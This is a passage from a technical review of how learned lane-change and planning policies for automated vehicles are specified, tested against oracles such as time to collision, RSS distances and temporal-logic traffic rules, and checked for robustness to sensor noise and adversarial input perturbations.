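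Only 20 of the 1,464 quantities are affected, but they include some of the most basic ones. SQuARE measures functional correctness as 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number considered. Without a requirements specification, nobody can say exactly which functions belong in B. If a tiny change of input can reverse the output, nobody can count A precisely either. The unaffected quantities, such as those for security and performance, do not make up for this.

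Interviews suggest that companies struggle with the same gap. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies, who found it difficult to specify requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and operational design domains instead. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. These practitioners reported unclear acceptance criteria and difficulty building a safety argument for learned systems, and knew of no generally effective solution to either problem. The sample cannot represent the industry, because it is small and seven of the nine were contacts of the researchers or their partners. But their companies range from large vehicle manufacturers to a firm with fewer than ten employees, and the 2023 study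 found a similar problem in perception.

Researchers have studied specification less than the networks themselves. *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain*, by Rabe, Milz and Mäder, reviews 52 publications up to 2020. Of these, 32 dealt with training or checking the model, 23 of them with a quantitative evaluation. Nine dealt with specifying the domain and the requirements, only one of them with a quantitative evaluation.

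### A design without separate parts

In a hand-written planner, one function might calculate the braking that a lane change would force on the car behind, while another compares it with the limit. A tester can run each function on its own, and an error in the comparison does not affect the calculation. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) lists the loss of this hierarchical decomposition among five open issues in applying ISO 26262 to machine learning. The others are new hazards from interaction with people, unfamiliar types of fault, dependence on incomplete training data, and required techniques that suit only conventional programming languages.

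Suppose the lane-change policy has two hidden layers with 64 units each. It then consists of 5,251 numbers: 896 that connect the inputs to the first layer, 4,160 that connect the first layer to the second, and 195 that lead to the outputs. Every unit in the first layer receives all thirteen inputs, so no unit deals only with the left lane or only with the car behind. An engineer can split the network between the two layers, but neither half has a requirement of its own to be checked against.

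Kuwajima and colleagues regard this lack of a design specification as unavoidable, because training finds values that engineers could not have chosen by hand. Developers can design the training data, and they can record the network's structure, the training settings and the random seeds so that others can reproduce the training. These records help explain how a network was produced, but a reviewer cannot use them to check a particular decision.

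### Numbers that an engineer cannot read

ISO 26262 recommends inspections and walk-throughs, in which people read the code to find mistakes. An engineer could read all 5,251 numbers in the example policy, but no single number represents the minimum gap. Reading them would not reveal, for example, that the policy ignores a car approaching at more than 40 m/s. Marko and colleagues note that design engineers typically cannot understand such a controller's decisions.

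Opacity hardly reduced the number of usable testing methods in the table above, since a tester can compare outputs with a specification without knowing how the network produced them. But opacity makes a passed test harder to interpret. In Becker and colleagues' example, a system that picks the right lane marking among stray ones by chance passes its test but might follow the wrong line if the paint were slightly different.

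Salay and Czarnecki treat a pass for the wrong reason as a form of unintended functionality and propose a new requirement that testers analyse why a component passed or failed. Koopman and Wagner explain that such a pass can occur when the network has learned an accidental correlation in its training data. For example, if the simulator always placed fast cars behind slow lorries, the lane-change policy could have learned to stay in its lane whenever it sees a lorry on the left. It would pass every simulated test with a fast car on the left but fail on the road when a fast car appears without a lorry.

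A tester can look for such a shortcut by changing one feature at a time. In the lane-marking case, the tester would erase the stray markings, then fade the correct one, and record what the system follows. With the lane-change policy, the tester would keep the fast car and remove the lorry. If the decision changes to "move left", the policy passed the earlier test by luck. If it does not, the tester has ruled out one wrong reason and can check the next.

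*Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026) describes a system from researchers at the driverless-car company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lets cars explain their decisions in real time. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish between an explanation, which describes the model's actual reasoning, and a justification, which the model produces by learning how a person might defend the decision. They say a justification may be easier to understand, but they do not accept it as a basis for safety assurance. If a policy moves left and gives the explanation "the left lane is free", a tester still has to check that the decision would change if the lane were occupied.

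### What old test results are worth after retraining

When programmers correct one function, they can trace which other functions use it and concentrate on testing those. In machine learning, a small change can alter the entire model once developers retrain it, which Kuwajima and colleagues call "Change Anything Change Everything". Suppose the lane-change policy pulls out in front of motorcycles, and the developers retrain it with more motorcycles in the simulator. All 5,251 numbers in the policy may change, and so may its decisions about lorries, which nobody meant to alter. Marko and colleagues warn of such side effects on functions already proven, and expect updates to need some kind of recertification.

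Test results from the old network are at best an indication of how the new one will behave, and their remaining value depends largely on how hard they are to replace. A computer can run a stored set of thirteen-number inputs through the new policy in seconds and repeat simulated drives overnight, but nobody can repeat a million miles on public roads under the same conditions. Road mileage is therefore the hardest evidence to replace, and it also covers situations nobody thought of simulating.

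Repeating the same tests is also less useful after a network is retrained. If developers add the failed cases to the training data, the new network will probably pass them, but that is weak evidence that it handles similar ones. Testers also tend to collect cases that exposed the old network's weaknesses, and the new network may have different ones. It also helps to run both versions on the same large set of new situations and have people examine only those where the decisions differ. This keeps the work manageable, but the two versions may still differ in situations outside the sample.

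A network's behaviour can change without retraining. An engineer interviewed by Song and colleagues reported that models developed in PyTorch, a framework for training networks, may behave differently after engineers convert and shrink them for the vehicle's computer. ISO 26262 recommends a back-to-back test, which compares a software model with the code derived from it. Salay and Czarnecki consider this test inapplicable to machine learning, but comparing the trained network with its converted version would serve much the same purpose, and the engineer's experience suggests it is worth doing.

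Another interviewee described critical failures that appear only occasionally and that testers struggle to reproduce under identical conditions. On its own, the lane-change network always produces the same output for the same thirteen input numbers, but in a vehicle, noise and timing alter these numbers slightly on every run. Koopman and Wagner add that some planners generate candidate paths at random, which makes tests of the whole system almost impossible to repeat. If such a failure does not return after retraining, the tester cannot tell whether the developers fixed it or it just did not occur this time.

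Finally, traffic changes. Marko and colleagues mention e-scooters as a new kind of road user and expect automated vehicles to alter how others behave. If drivers learn that automated cars always give way, they may cut in more often than they did during the tests. The test results can then stop being valid even though the network hasn't changed.

### How does a test know that a decision was wrong?

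A tester without a complete requirement can still run the lane-change policy a million times, but it is hard to tell which of the million decisions were wrong. Software engineers call a rule or procedure for telling this a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. A program that sorts names has a simple oracle, because anybody can check whether the names are in order. For driving, Wäschle and colleagues doubt that a conventional program could easily monitor a learned trajectory planner, because there are so many ways to plan a trajectory.

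Testers therefore use partial substitutes. Each can miss bad decisions and reject decisions that a reasonable person would accept.

### Collisions and near misses

The most obvious oracle is whether the vehicle crashes. A simulator can check this automatically, without a theory of good driving. But this oracle misses any bad decision that another road user corrects for. If the vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead of a fast car and that car's simulated driver brakes hard enough to avoid a collision, the test counts as a pass.

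A crash can also happen without a wrong decision, because surrounding traffic can make a collision unavoidable (Enişer, 2025). Enişer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, therefore compares the policy under test with an optimal policy. A crash reveals a bug only if the optimal policy could have avoided it from the same starting point. Where chance plays a part, the tested policy has a bug if it is more likely to fail than the optimal one. This definition is clear, but nobody has an optimal policy for motorway traffic to compare against.

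Near-miss measures catch some of the bad decisions that end without a crash. The most common is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 3 seconds. A tester might reject every lane change with a value below 2 seconds. But a lane change that leaves a gap of only 2 metres would pass if both cars drive at the same speed, because the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. The measure also raises false alarms. A car approaching a lorry may have a low time to collision just before it changes lane, even if it does so in good time and both drivers are in control of the situation.

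### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane. The car in front may brake as hard as physically plausible at any moment. The car behind may still be accelerating while its driver or computer responds, and then brakes with at least a certain force. The distance must be large enough to avoid a collision even then:

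d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the response time of the rear car
- a: the highest acceleration of the rear car during its response time
- b_min: the braking that the rear car will at least apply after that
- b_max: the hardest braking expected of the front car

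Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s². The front car brakes at the maximum rate of 8 m/s². During its response time, the rear car covers 15 + 0.25 metres and speeds up to 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/8 = 120.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops within 30²/16 = 56.3 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres.

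A driver who follows the British Highway Code's two-second rule leaves 60 metres at this speed, so an RSS oracle with these values would fail a driver whom most people consider careful. Most of the 79 metres comes from assuming that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front car. If both brake at 8 m/s², the formula gives 19 metres, which is about 0.6 seconds of driving and closer than most instructors would allow. RSS therefore replaces the question of whether the distance was safe with a choice of braking values, which somebody still has to make but which is easier to discuss openly.

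Another kind of false alarm arises when a third driver cuts in and makes the distance too short, through no fault of the vehicle under test. RSS specifies how the vehicle must respond once the distance is too short, so a tester has to check the response as well as the distance. An oracle that only compares the distance with d_min will wrongly record the cut-in as a failure of the vehicle under test.

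The distance rule also cannot detect some errors. A policy that never overtakes, or that weaves between two lanes with ample gaps, can keep every minimum distance. The calculation also fails if the front car decelerates faster than b_max, for instance because it hits a barrier.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Traffic law covers more than distances, so researchers translate its rules into formulas that a computer can check against a recorded or simulated drive. They mostly use temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with expressions such as "always", "until" and "at some later time". Linear temporal logic expresses the order of events, and metric temporal logic adds durations, such as "within three seconds".

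Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations requires drivers, as a rule, to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a project in which a language model proposes driving actions, uses this rule as an example and expresses it in a version of linear temporal logic for drives of finite length. In simplified form, such a formula reads:

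always (vehicle *o* is ahead in the same lane → distance to *o* ≥ safe distance to *o*)

The law gives no figure for the safe distance. *SanDRA* calculates it from the speeds and braking ability of both vehicles. It assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake harder, and this assumption also accounts for most of the 79 metres above. The researchers put the rules into a separate check instead of the language model's instructions, because they expect a model to interpret written rules ambiguously.

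The German text also includes the words "as a rule", which allow exceptions without specifying them. Whoever writes the formula has to specify them, for instance by suspending the rule for three seconds after another car cuts in. Section 7(5), on lane changes, is even harder to formalise. It permits a lane change only if the driver can rule out any danger to others, so the writer of the formula has to decide what counts as danger. The limit of 3 m/s² for the car behind is one possible answer, but it is not in the law.

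Several recent projects try to make this translation easier or more faithful. The survey *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses a language model to translate traffic rules from ordinary language into metric temporal logic. This reduces the manual work, but if the model mistranslates a rule, the oracle will enforce the wrong one, so a person should still check each formula. The survey also covers defeasible deontic logic, which represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions and lets a specific rule override a general one, as when a police officer directs traffic across a solid line. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gathers work on formal rules for motorways and intersections and on monitoring whether a vehicle obeys them. *MakSafe* (2026) presents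 a framework for specifying road-safety rules in terms of space and time and checking whether vehicles comply.

*Mind the Gaps* (2025) turns rules from the UK Highway Code into logic for both human and automated drivers. Logs from a vehicle that breaks a rule can support legal reasoning about the violation and the penalty. The system relies on correct sensor readings, which is a serious limitation on the road because it cannot detect a violation involving a car that the sensors missed. This matters less in a simulator, where the tester can apply the rules to the true positions of all vehicles.

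Even a perfect translation of traffic law would miss decisions that are legal but bad. Shinde and colleagues separate legal compliance from behavioural norms such as courtesy and predictability, which they consider harder to specify. They warn that a vehicle that obeys the law but ignores these norms creates hazards. For example, a policy that changes lane five times in a minute may break no rule but still confuse drivers behind it. A strict oracle would also reject sensible violations, such as briefly crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen ladder.

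### Metamorphic relations

A tester who doesn't know the right decision may still know how it should change when the situation changes. A metamorphic relation is a rule that a given change in input must produce a given change in output, or none. For example, if the lane-change policy does not move left when a car is 40 metres behind in the left lane, it must not move left when that car is only 30 metres behind and everything else is the same. If the policy moves left at 30 metres but not at 40, the tester can tell that at least one of the two decisions is wrong without knowing the correct minimum gap.

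Salay and Czarnecki recommend including such relations in a partial specification. They call the general form an equivariant and write it as F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)), where F is the learned function, I an input, g a change to the input and g′ the matching change to the output. If g′ leaves the output unchanged, they call the relation an invariant. In the lane-change example, g could swap the measurements for the left and right lanes, and g′ would then swap "move left" and "move right".

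This mirror relation would raise false alarms in countries that forbid overtaking on the slower side, where moving left past a lorry is correct and moving right past it is illegal. So a metamorphic relation is itself a requirement that can be wrong. Small violations may also be unimportant. If overtaking would gain only a second, a policy that moves left in one case and stays in lane in a nearly identical one is inconsistent but not unsafe.

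Metamorphic relations are blind to consistent mistakes. A policy that always answers "move left", whatever is coming, passes the 30- and 40-metre test perfectly.

Enişer uses metamorphic relations to find bugs in a policy without knowing the optimal one. The method relies on relaxation, which means making a situation easier, for example by removing a car from the road. An optimal driver should do at least as well in the easier situation, so if the policy avoids a crash with the extra car present but crashes without it, the crash was avoidable and the policy has a bug. The thesis includes motorway traffic among its case studies. The argument may not hold when simulated drivers react to one another, because removing one car may let another speed up, and the new situation may then not be easier.

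Enişer also developed NOMOS, a language in which testers write relations between several inputs and outputs. A program then searches for violations. The 30- and 40-metre relation compares two decisions, unlike the rear-vehicle requirement, which applies to each decision separately. Many properties that people expect of a policy also compare decisions, and they cannot be expressed as a list of individually correct answers.

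### Other planners and human drivers as the reference

In differential testing, the tester gives two systems the same input and looks for disagreements. Salay and Czarnecki cite a proposal to run two different autopilots in one vehicle and record when they disagree, as a way to find difficult situations. The method suits this purpose, but a disagreement does not prove that either planner is wrong, since one may overtake while the other waits, and both may be right. If developers trained both on similar data, they may also make the same mistake, which the comparison will not reveal.

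*MoDitector* (2025) automates a related judgement with an oracle meant to identify which module of a driving system caused a dangerous situation. To check the oracle, the researchers reran each situation and replaced the suspected module's output with a perfect one from the moment of its first error. For perception, they used the true positions of objects from the simulator. Planning had no single correct answer because so many trajectories are possible, so they used immediate braking as the safest option. They conclude that the oracle identifies the responsible module accurately.

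Braking is a reasonable reference if the danger is ahead, but on a motorway with a fast car close behind, it may cause a rear-end collision. Immediate braking would therefore need at least an exception for traffic from behind to serve as an oracle for lane changes. If braking prevents a crash, this proves only that the crash was avoidable at that moment. The planner's choice might still have been reasonable given the information available to it.

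Human driving can also serve as a reference. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees regards predefined certification scenarios as the minimum and human driving statistics as the more demanding comparison. But these statistics cannot show whether a particular lane change was wrong. An open-loop test can compare a single decision with what a recorded human driver did, but it counts every acceptable alternative as wrong and the driver's mistakes as correct.

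A model of a competent driver avoids some of these problems. UN Regulation No. 157 contains one for judging whether a driver could have prevented a collision when another car cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². A tester can apply the same model to the driver behind a car controlled by the lane-change policy. The earlier formula, Δv²/(2d), left out this driver's reaction time. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the 1.15-second delay. The 17-metre gap allowed in the boundary test therefore leaves 5.5 metres, and avoiding a collision within that distance requires braking at 9.1 m/s². This exceeds the modelled driver's limit, so the driver would crash and the rear-vehicle requirement as written is too lenient.

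The next table applies these oracles to three lane changes. In each, the policy's vehicle travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and moves left in front of another car. The RSS values are the same as above, but the policy's vehicle is now the front car.

| Oracle | Car 60 m behind, closing at 10 m/s | Car 17 m behind, closing at 10 m/s | Car 5 m behind, same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-vehicle rule, at most 3 m/s², instant reaction | Pass (0.8 m/s²) | Pass (2.9 m/s²) | Pass (no braking) |
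| Time to collision, at least 2 s | Pass (6 s) | Fail (1.7 s) | Pass (infinite) |
| RSS distance | Fail (141 m needed) | Fail (141 m needed) | Fail (58 m needed) |
| Reference driver, at most 7.6 m/s² | Pass (1.0 m/s²) | Fail (9.1 m/s²) | Pass (no braking) |

Most drivers would accept the lane change at 60 metres and object to the other two. None of the four oracles matches their judgement in all three cases. RSS rejects all three changes, including the one that forces the car behind to slow down only gently. The other three oracles accept a cut-in 5 metres ahead of another car, because it requires no braking as long as no car changes speed.

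A tester could combine time to collision with time gap, as Shinde and colleagues do, by adding a minimum time gap of one second. The car behind has a time gap of 1.7 seconds in the first case, 0.5 seconds in the second and 0.2 seconds in the third, so the new rule classifies all three correctly, but it is easy to find a case where it fails. A car 50 metres behind at 45 m/s, which drivers do reach on unrestricted German motorways, has a time gap of 1.1 seconds and a time to collision of 2.5 seconds. The lane change passes both rules. When the reference driver starts to brake, 27 metres remain, and avoiding a crash takes a deceleration of at least 7.4 m/s², close to the most this driver can achieve.

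## How does robustness testing of driving decisions work, and what has it found?

In robustness testing, the tester deliberately adds errors to the lane-change policy's input and checks whether its decisions stay acceptable. Such errors occur on the road because the policy receives only measurements. A gap that the sensors report as 20 metres may really be 19.5 or 20.5 metres, and a car may be missing from the object list. The oracles compared above, by contrast, judge lane changes at distances that the tester knows exactly.

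### Unchanged decisions and safe decisions

Many researchers start from local robustness. A policy π is locally robust at an input x if its decision stays the same for every input within a distance ε of x:

π(x′) = π(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each input i

Distance here means the largest change in any single input. Since the thirteen inputs mix metres and metres per second, the tester has to rescale them or set a separate ε for each. If a policy outputs an acceleration instead of a manoeuvre, a small change in the output is tolerable, such as braking at 6 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², but accelerating instead of braking is not. The training method in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) limits the average squared difference between the accelerations that a policy chooses with and without the disturbance.

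Local robustness needs no test oracle, because the tester compares the policy's decisions only with each other. For the same reason, it does not guarantee safety. Suppose the measured gap to the car behind on the left is 20 metres, with an error of up to 0.5 metres, and the rear-vehicle rule allows at most 3 m/s² of braking. If that car is closing at 15 m/s, a lane change would force it to brake at 5.5 to 5.8 m/s². A policy that chooses "move left" for every gap between 19.5 and 20.5 metres is locally robust, even though each of these decisions breaks the rule.

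If the car closes at 11 m/s instead, the limit is a gap of 20.2 metres. A policy that follows the rule exactly keeps its lane at 20 metres and moves left at 20.5. The policy is therefore not locally robust at 20 metres, even though it is right to change its decision.

This policy can still cause harm when the sensors are wrong. If the true gap is 20 metres and the sensors report 20.5, it moves left when it should not. A better criterion therefore compares the decision on the disturbed input with the true situation:

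π(x + δ) ∈ S(x) for every error δ with |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

Here x is the true situation, δ the measurement error and S(x) the set of decisions that are safe in x. To meet this criterion at a closing speed of 11 m/s, the policy has to refuse every measured gap below 20.7 metres. The decision still changes at 20.7 metres, but both decisions are safe there. If the measured closing speed can also be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the true closing speed may be 11.5 m/s, and the policy has to refuse measured gaps below about 22.5 metres. The speed error adds nearly four times as much to the minimum gap as the gap error does.

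The drawback is that S(x) again requires an oracle. Some researchers also measure how steady a policy's output is. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) compares the actions of two policies on 100 observations per noise level. With noise of 10% of the input range, the new method reduced the variance of the actions by 79.7 percentage points relative to the baseline. Steady actions can still be wrong, so the safety cost is more relevant. Under noise, it stayed almost the same with the new method but rose significantly with the baseline. The reduction in variance weakened once the noise was strong enough to overwhelm the input.

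### Choosing the disturbance

A tester can introduce errors at any point between the sensors and the wheels. *FaultGene* (2026) connects hardware to a simulator and introduces errors near the sensors. It delays sensor data, treats data that arrive too late as dropped frames, and shifts or rotates the sensors' assumed mounting positions. It also flips individual bits in the processors' registers and lets the resulting errors spread through later calculations.

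Editing the object list is a simpler way to test the lane-change policy. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) introduce six types of error into this list: a missed vehicle, a blind region, a phantom vehicle, a shifted position, a rotated view and a delay. The policy receives the same input whether a car is missing because of fog or because of a dirty lens, so one test covers both causes. But the test does not measure how often either occurs, and it does not work for an end-to-end model without an object list.

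Local robustness also does not account for missed vehicles. If a motorcycle 10 metres behind disappears from the list, the gap input jumps to whatever value stands for an empty lane, perhaps 200 metres. A small ε, such as half a metre, does not cover that jump, so the tester has to treat missed vehicles as a separate disturbance.

Other drivers can also be a disturbance, even when the measurements are perfect. They may cut in, brake for no reason or refuse to let anyone merge.

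### How large should the disturbance be?

The size of the perturbations should come from measured errors. A perception-error model describes statistically how the object list differs from the true scene, so a simulator can produce plausible errors without simulating cameras or radar. In their review of these models, Nascimento and colleagues point out that some start from the objects actually present, so they can omit or displace a car but can't add one that isn't there. Others learn from recorded data how errors develop over time.

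In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) use a simple model in which the error in sensed positions has a standard deviation of 0.1% of the distance. At 20 metres, this is 2 centimetres, so an error of half a metre would practically never occur. They also consider positions that another vehicle reports by radio, which include the error in that vehicle's own location. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the upper end of their main range, about four reports in five would be wrong by more than half a metre. An ε of 0.5 metres is therefore very cautious for sensed positions and far too lenient for positions reported by radio.

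*REINS* (2026), which presents a trajectory planner, scales the noise to the standard deviation of each input variable rather than to the error of a sensor. If gaps in the test traffic had a standard deviation of 40 metres, 5% noise would mean typical errors of 2 metres, however good the sensors were. This is a reasonable way to compare planners, but it does not measure how a planner would perform with a particular car's sensors.

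### Running the test and plotting the result

The tester then runs the same scenarios in closed loop with and without the disturbance and increases its size in steps. The closed loop shows whether later decisions correct an error or add to it. The result is a curve of failures against disturbance size. *REINS* gives collision rates for its own planner, which simulates several steps ahead before it accepts an action, and for Plan-R1, the strongest competing planner. Both drove on a simulated highway:

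| Disturbance | Collision rate of REINS | Collision rate of Plan-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | 12.83% |
| 2.5% noise | 5.92% | 13.71% |
| 5% noise | 6.51% | 15.42% |
| 10% noise | 8.14% | 19.87% |
| 5% of frames dropped | 6.88% | 16.50% |

*REINS* concludes that its planner degrades more slowly than Plan-R1 as noise increases. At the highest noise level, the increase is 2.5 percentage points for its planner and 7.0 for Plan-R1. Relative to the starting values, the increases are much closer, at 44% and 55%, so most of the planner's advantage exists without any noise.

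The behaviour of surrounding traffic had a similar effect. In recorded German motorway traffic, *REINS* compares cars that follow their recorded paths with cars that react to the planner once they come near it. With reacting cars, the collision rate rose from 6.12% to 6.94% for REINS and from 12.78% to 15.36% for Plan-R1. These increases are almost the same as those from moderate (5%) sensor noise on the simulated highway, so a robustness curve needs a description of the traffic model.

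### Random and worst-case disturbances

Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues (2023) review test methods in *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* and group sudden obstacles, unexpected weather, cyber-attacks and altered sensor inputs together as adversarial testing. Separating accidental errors from the most harmful error possible is more useful, and *ReasonBreak* (2026) does this for a vision-language-action model. In open-loop tests, the researchers search for the most effective disturbance to estimate an upper bound. In closed-loop tests, they corrupt each text input once at random, because searching at every step would be unrealistic while the vehicle is driving.

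A random test draws errors from a stated distribution and estimates how often the policy fails. The estimate is only as realistic as the distribution. In a worst-case test, the tester looks for the most damaging error within set limits. A tester who has the network's weights can use the gradient, which gives the change in output for a small change in each input. Without the weights, a search algorithm can try many disturbances and repeatedly refine the most harmful ones. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a search of this kind over camera and lidar faults, which found safety violations in the industrial driving system Apollo.

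Random tests can easily miss failures that a gradient method finds. Suppose all thirteen inputs influence the lane-change decision equally and each can be wrong by up to ε. If every input is off by the full ε in the direction that pushes the decision the same way, the total effect is thirteen times that of a single error. Random errors mostly cancel out. If they are uniformly distributed, only about one disturbance in 200 million reaches four-fifths of the maximum effect. A million random trials would probably miss a failure that requires such a disturbance, but a gradient method may find it in a few dozen steps.

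However, a worst-case failure is weak evidence of how often accidents would happen, because thirteen independent errors will hardly ever combine in the harmful way. Errors are more likely to do so if they share a cause, such as a badly mounted sensor that makes every gap look too long. A search that finds no harmful disturbance also does not prove that none exists, which would take a mathematical proof.

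### Which perception errors cause collisions

The largest of these experiments did not test a learned policy. Nascimento and colleagues simulated a vehicle crossing an intersection without traffic lights, using a simple hand-written decision module that looks for a gap in the cross traffic. They analysed 18,356 runs, 9,661 of them with added perception errors. The errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision, from a baseline of about 1 in 100. The effect varied with the type of error:

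| Error in the object list | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without added errors |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Rotated view | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delay | 1.8 times |
| Shifted position | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

Errors with a 1% or 5% probability of occurring had no measurable effect on collisions, but errors with a 50% probability multiplied the odds of a collision by 8.5. A delay of 20 simulation cycles also had no measurable effect, while a delay of 40 cycles tripled the odds.

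Some results depend on the layout of the intersection. Rotating the view 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while the same rotation to the left had no measurable effect, so testing only left rotations would have missed this effect. Errors about the third crossing car reduced the odds of a collision to about a quarter.

The study also found that the vehicle's minimum distance to other cars shrank by 1.62 metres when errors had a probability of 1% and by 1.52 metres at 25%. This is puzzling because, if the errors caused the reduction, rare errors should have had a much smaller effect than frequent ones. The runs with and without errors may have differed in some other way. The collision odds look more trustworthy, since they stayed close to the baseline when errors were rare.

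### Trajectory predictors

The prediction step before the planner also has to work with imperfect measurements. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that most prediction methods assume error-free records of past movement, although no vehicle has such records. Salehi and colleagues have since tested five recent predictors on Argoverse 2, a dataset of about 250,000 recorded scenes. Each predictor outputs six possible paths over the next six seconds, and the researchers measured how far the end of the best path was from the vehicle's true position.

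For DeMo++, the most robust of the five, this error was 1.12 metres on clean data and 1.39 metres with ordinary sensor noise. It rose to 3.40 metres, roughly the width of a lane, when positions outside the sensors' view came by radio with errors that had a standard deviation of 2 metres. The share of vehicles for which all six paths ended more than 2 metres from the truth grew from 12% to 33%. Even vehicles that the sensors had observed directly for more than 90% of the time had a 37% larger final error, so a few bad positions are enough to make predictions worse. The largest increase in error for any of the five predictors was sixfold.

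Lane changes may suffer more than these averages suggest. In *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026), noise reduced prediction accuracy faster for lane changes than for lane keeping. The paper's explanation is that a lane change begins with slight sideways movements, which noise easily hides. When a planner is about to move the vehicle into a gap, the most important car to predict is one about to enter the same gap.

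Both studies are open-loop, so neither shows how many of these prediction errors would lead to a crash. A planner with generous margins might keep most of them from causing one.

### Learned policies under random errors and unusual traffic

Policies trained by reinforcement learning cope fairly well with random errors. *V-Max* (2025) started one such policy from disturbed positions in 294 recorded scenarios, and its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0% (from about five scenarios to nine), an increase that could be due to chance. A policy trained by imitation learning, which collided in 8.9% of the undisturbed scenarios, deteriorated much more.

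*CoPark* (2026) added noise to the observed positions and headings of other vehicles for a parking policy trained only on perfect observations. At the highest noise level, collisions with other vehicles rose from 2.4% to 5.6%, and the share of successful parking manoeuvres fell from 84.7% to 75.6%. Collisions with fixed obstacles hardly changed. The policy steers along a plan based on a map of the fixed surroundings, which the noise did not affect.

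Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, left the inputs correct and disturbed the execution of the planners' steering and acceleration commands instead. They ran five planners on a standard set of recorded scenarios, three times for each noise setting. One type of noise was jitter, drawn afresh at every step. The other was drift, in which an error persists for about half a second, as in a crosswind. The scores, out of 100, combine collisions with progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules:

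| Planner | Training | No noise | Strong jitter | Strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | None (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation learning | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | Imitation learning | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

Canevaro and colleagues used the same value of σ for jitter and drift, but σ is the standard deviation of the error only for jitter. For drift, the standard deviation is σ/√(2θ), where θ is the rate at which the error returns to zero. With their θ of 2 per second, drift is about half as large as jitter at any moment, yet it degraded the performance of every planner in the table more. Tests that draw new noise for each frame therefore probably underestimate the effect of real errors, many of which persist.

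Unusual driving by others can be more dangerous than noise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports no collisions for its policy in ordinary multi-lane traffic. When other vehicles forced lane changes, the collision rate was 13.4%, although the policy's average speed fell by less than 10%.

### Learned policies in the worst case

The results look very different when somebody searches for harmful disturbances. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* tested policies on a left turn across oncoming traffic in simulation. Their inputs resemble those of the lane-change policy: the vehicle's own speed and heading, plus the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. A second learned agent chose small changes to these inputs with the aim of causing a collision. The table gives the collision rates over 200 test drives:

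| Policy | No disturbance | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (standard training) | 0% | 58.7% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| SAC (standard training) | 0% | 0.6% | 64.6% | 93.5% |
| SAC-Lag (training with a safety constraint) | 0% | 1.4% | 83.3% | 92.3% |
| DARRL (training against disturbances) | 1.5% | 2.5% | 42.8% | 31.8% |
| IGCARL (training against disturbances) | 0% | 4.0% | 25.5% | 12.8% |

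PPO and SAC are two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms. Without a disturbance, their policies had indistinguishable collision rates, but at a disturbance of ε = 0.01, one crashed in more than half of its drives and the other almost never crashed. The safety constraint in SAC-Lag gave no lasting protection, presumably because a policy cannot keep a safe distance when its distance input is wrong.

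ε is measured on the scale of the network's inputs, so its physical size depends on how the developers scaled them. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) uses a similar policy that observes vehicles up to 200 metres away. If that range were scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 would be an error of 10 metres, far more than the sensor noise in Salehi and colleagues' model. Without knowing the scaling, a reader cannot judge whether a collision rate of 93.5% is alarming or only shows that a policy fails on unrealistic inputs.

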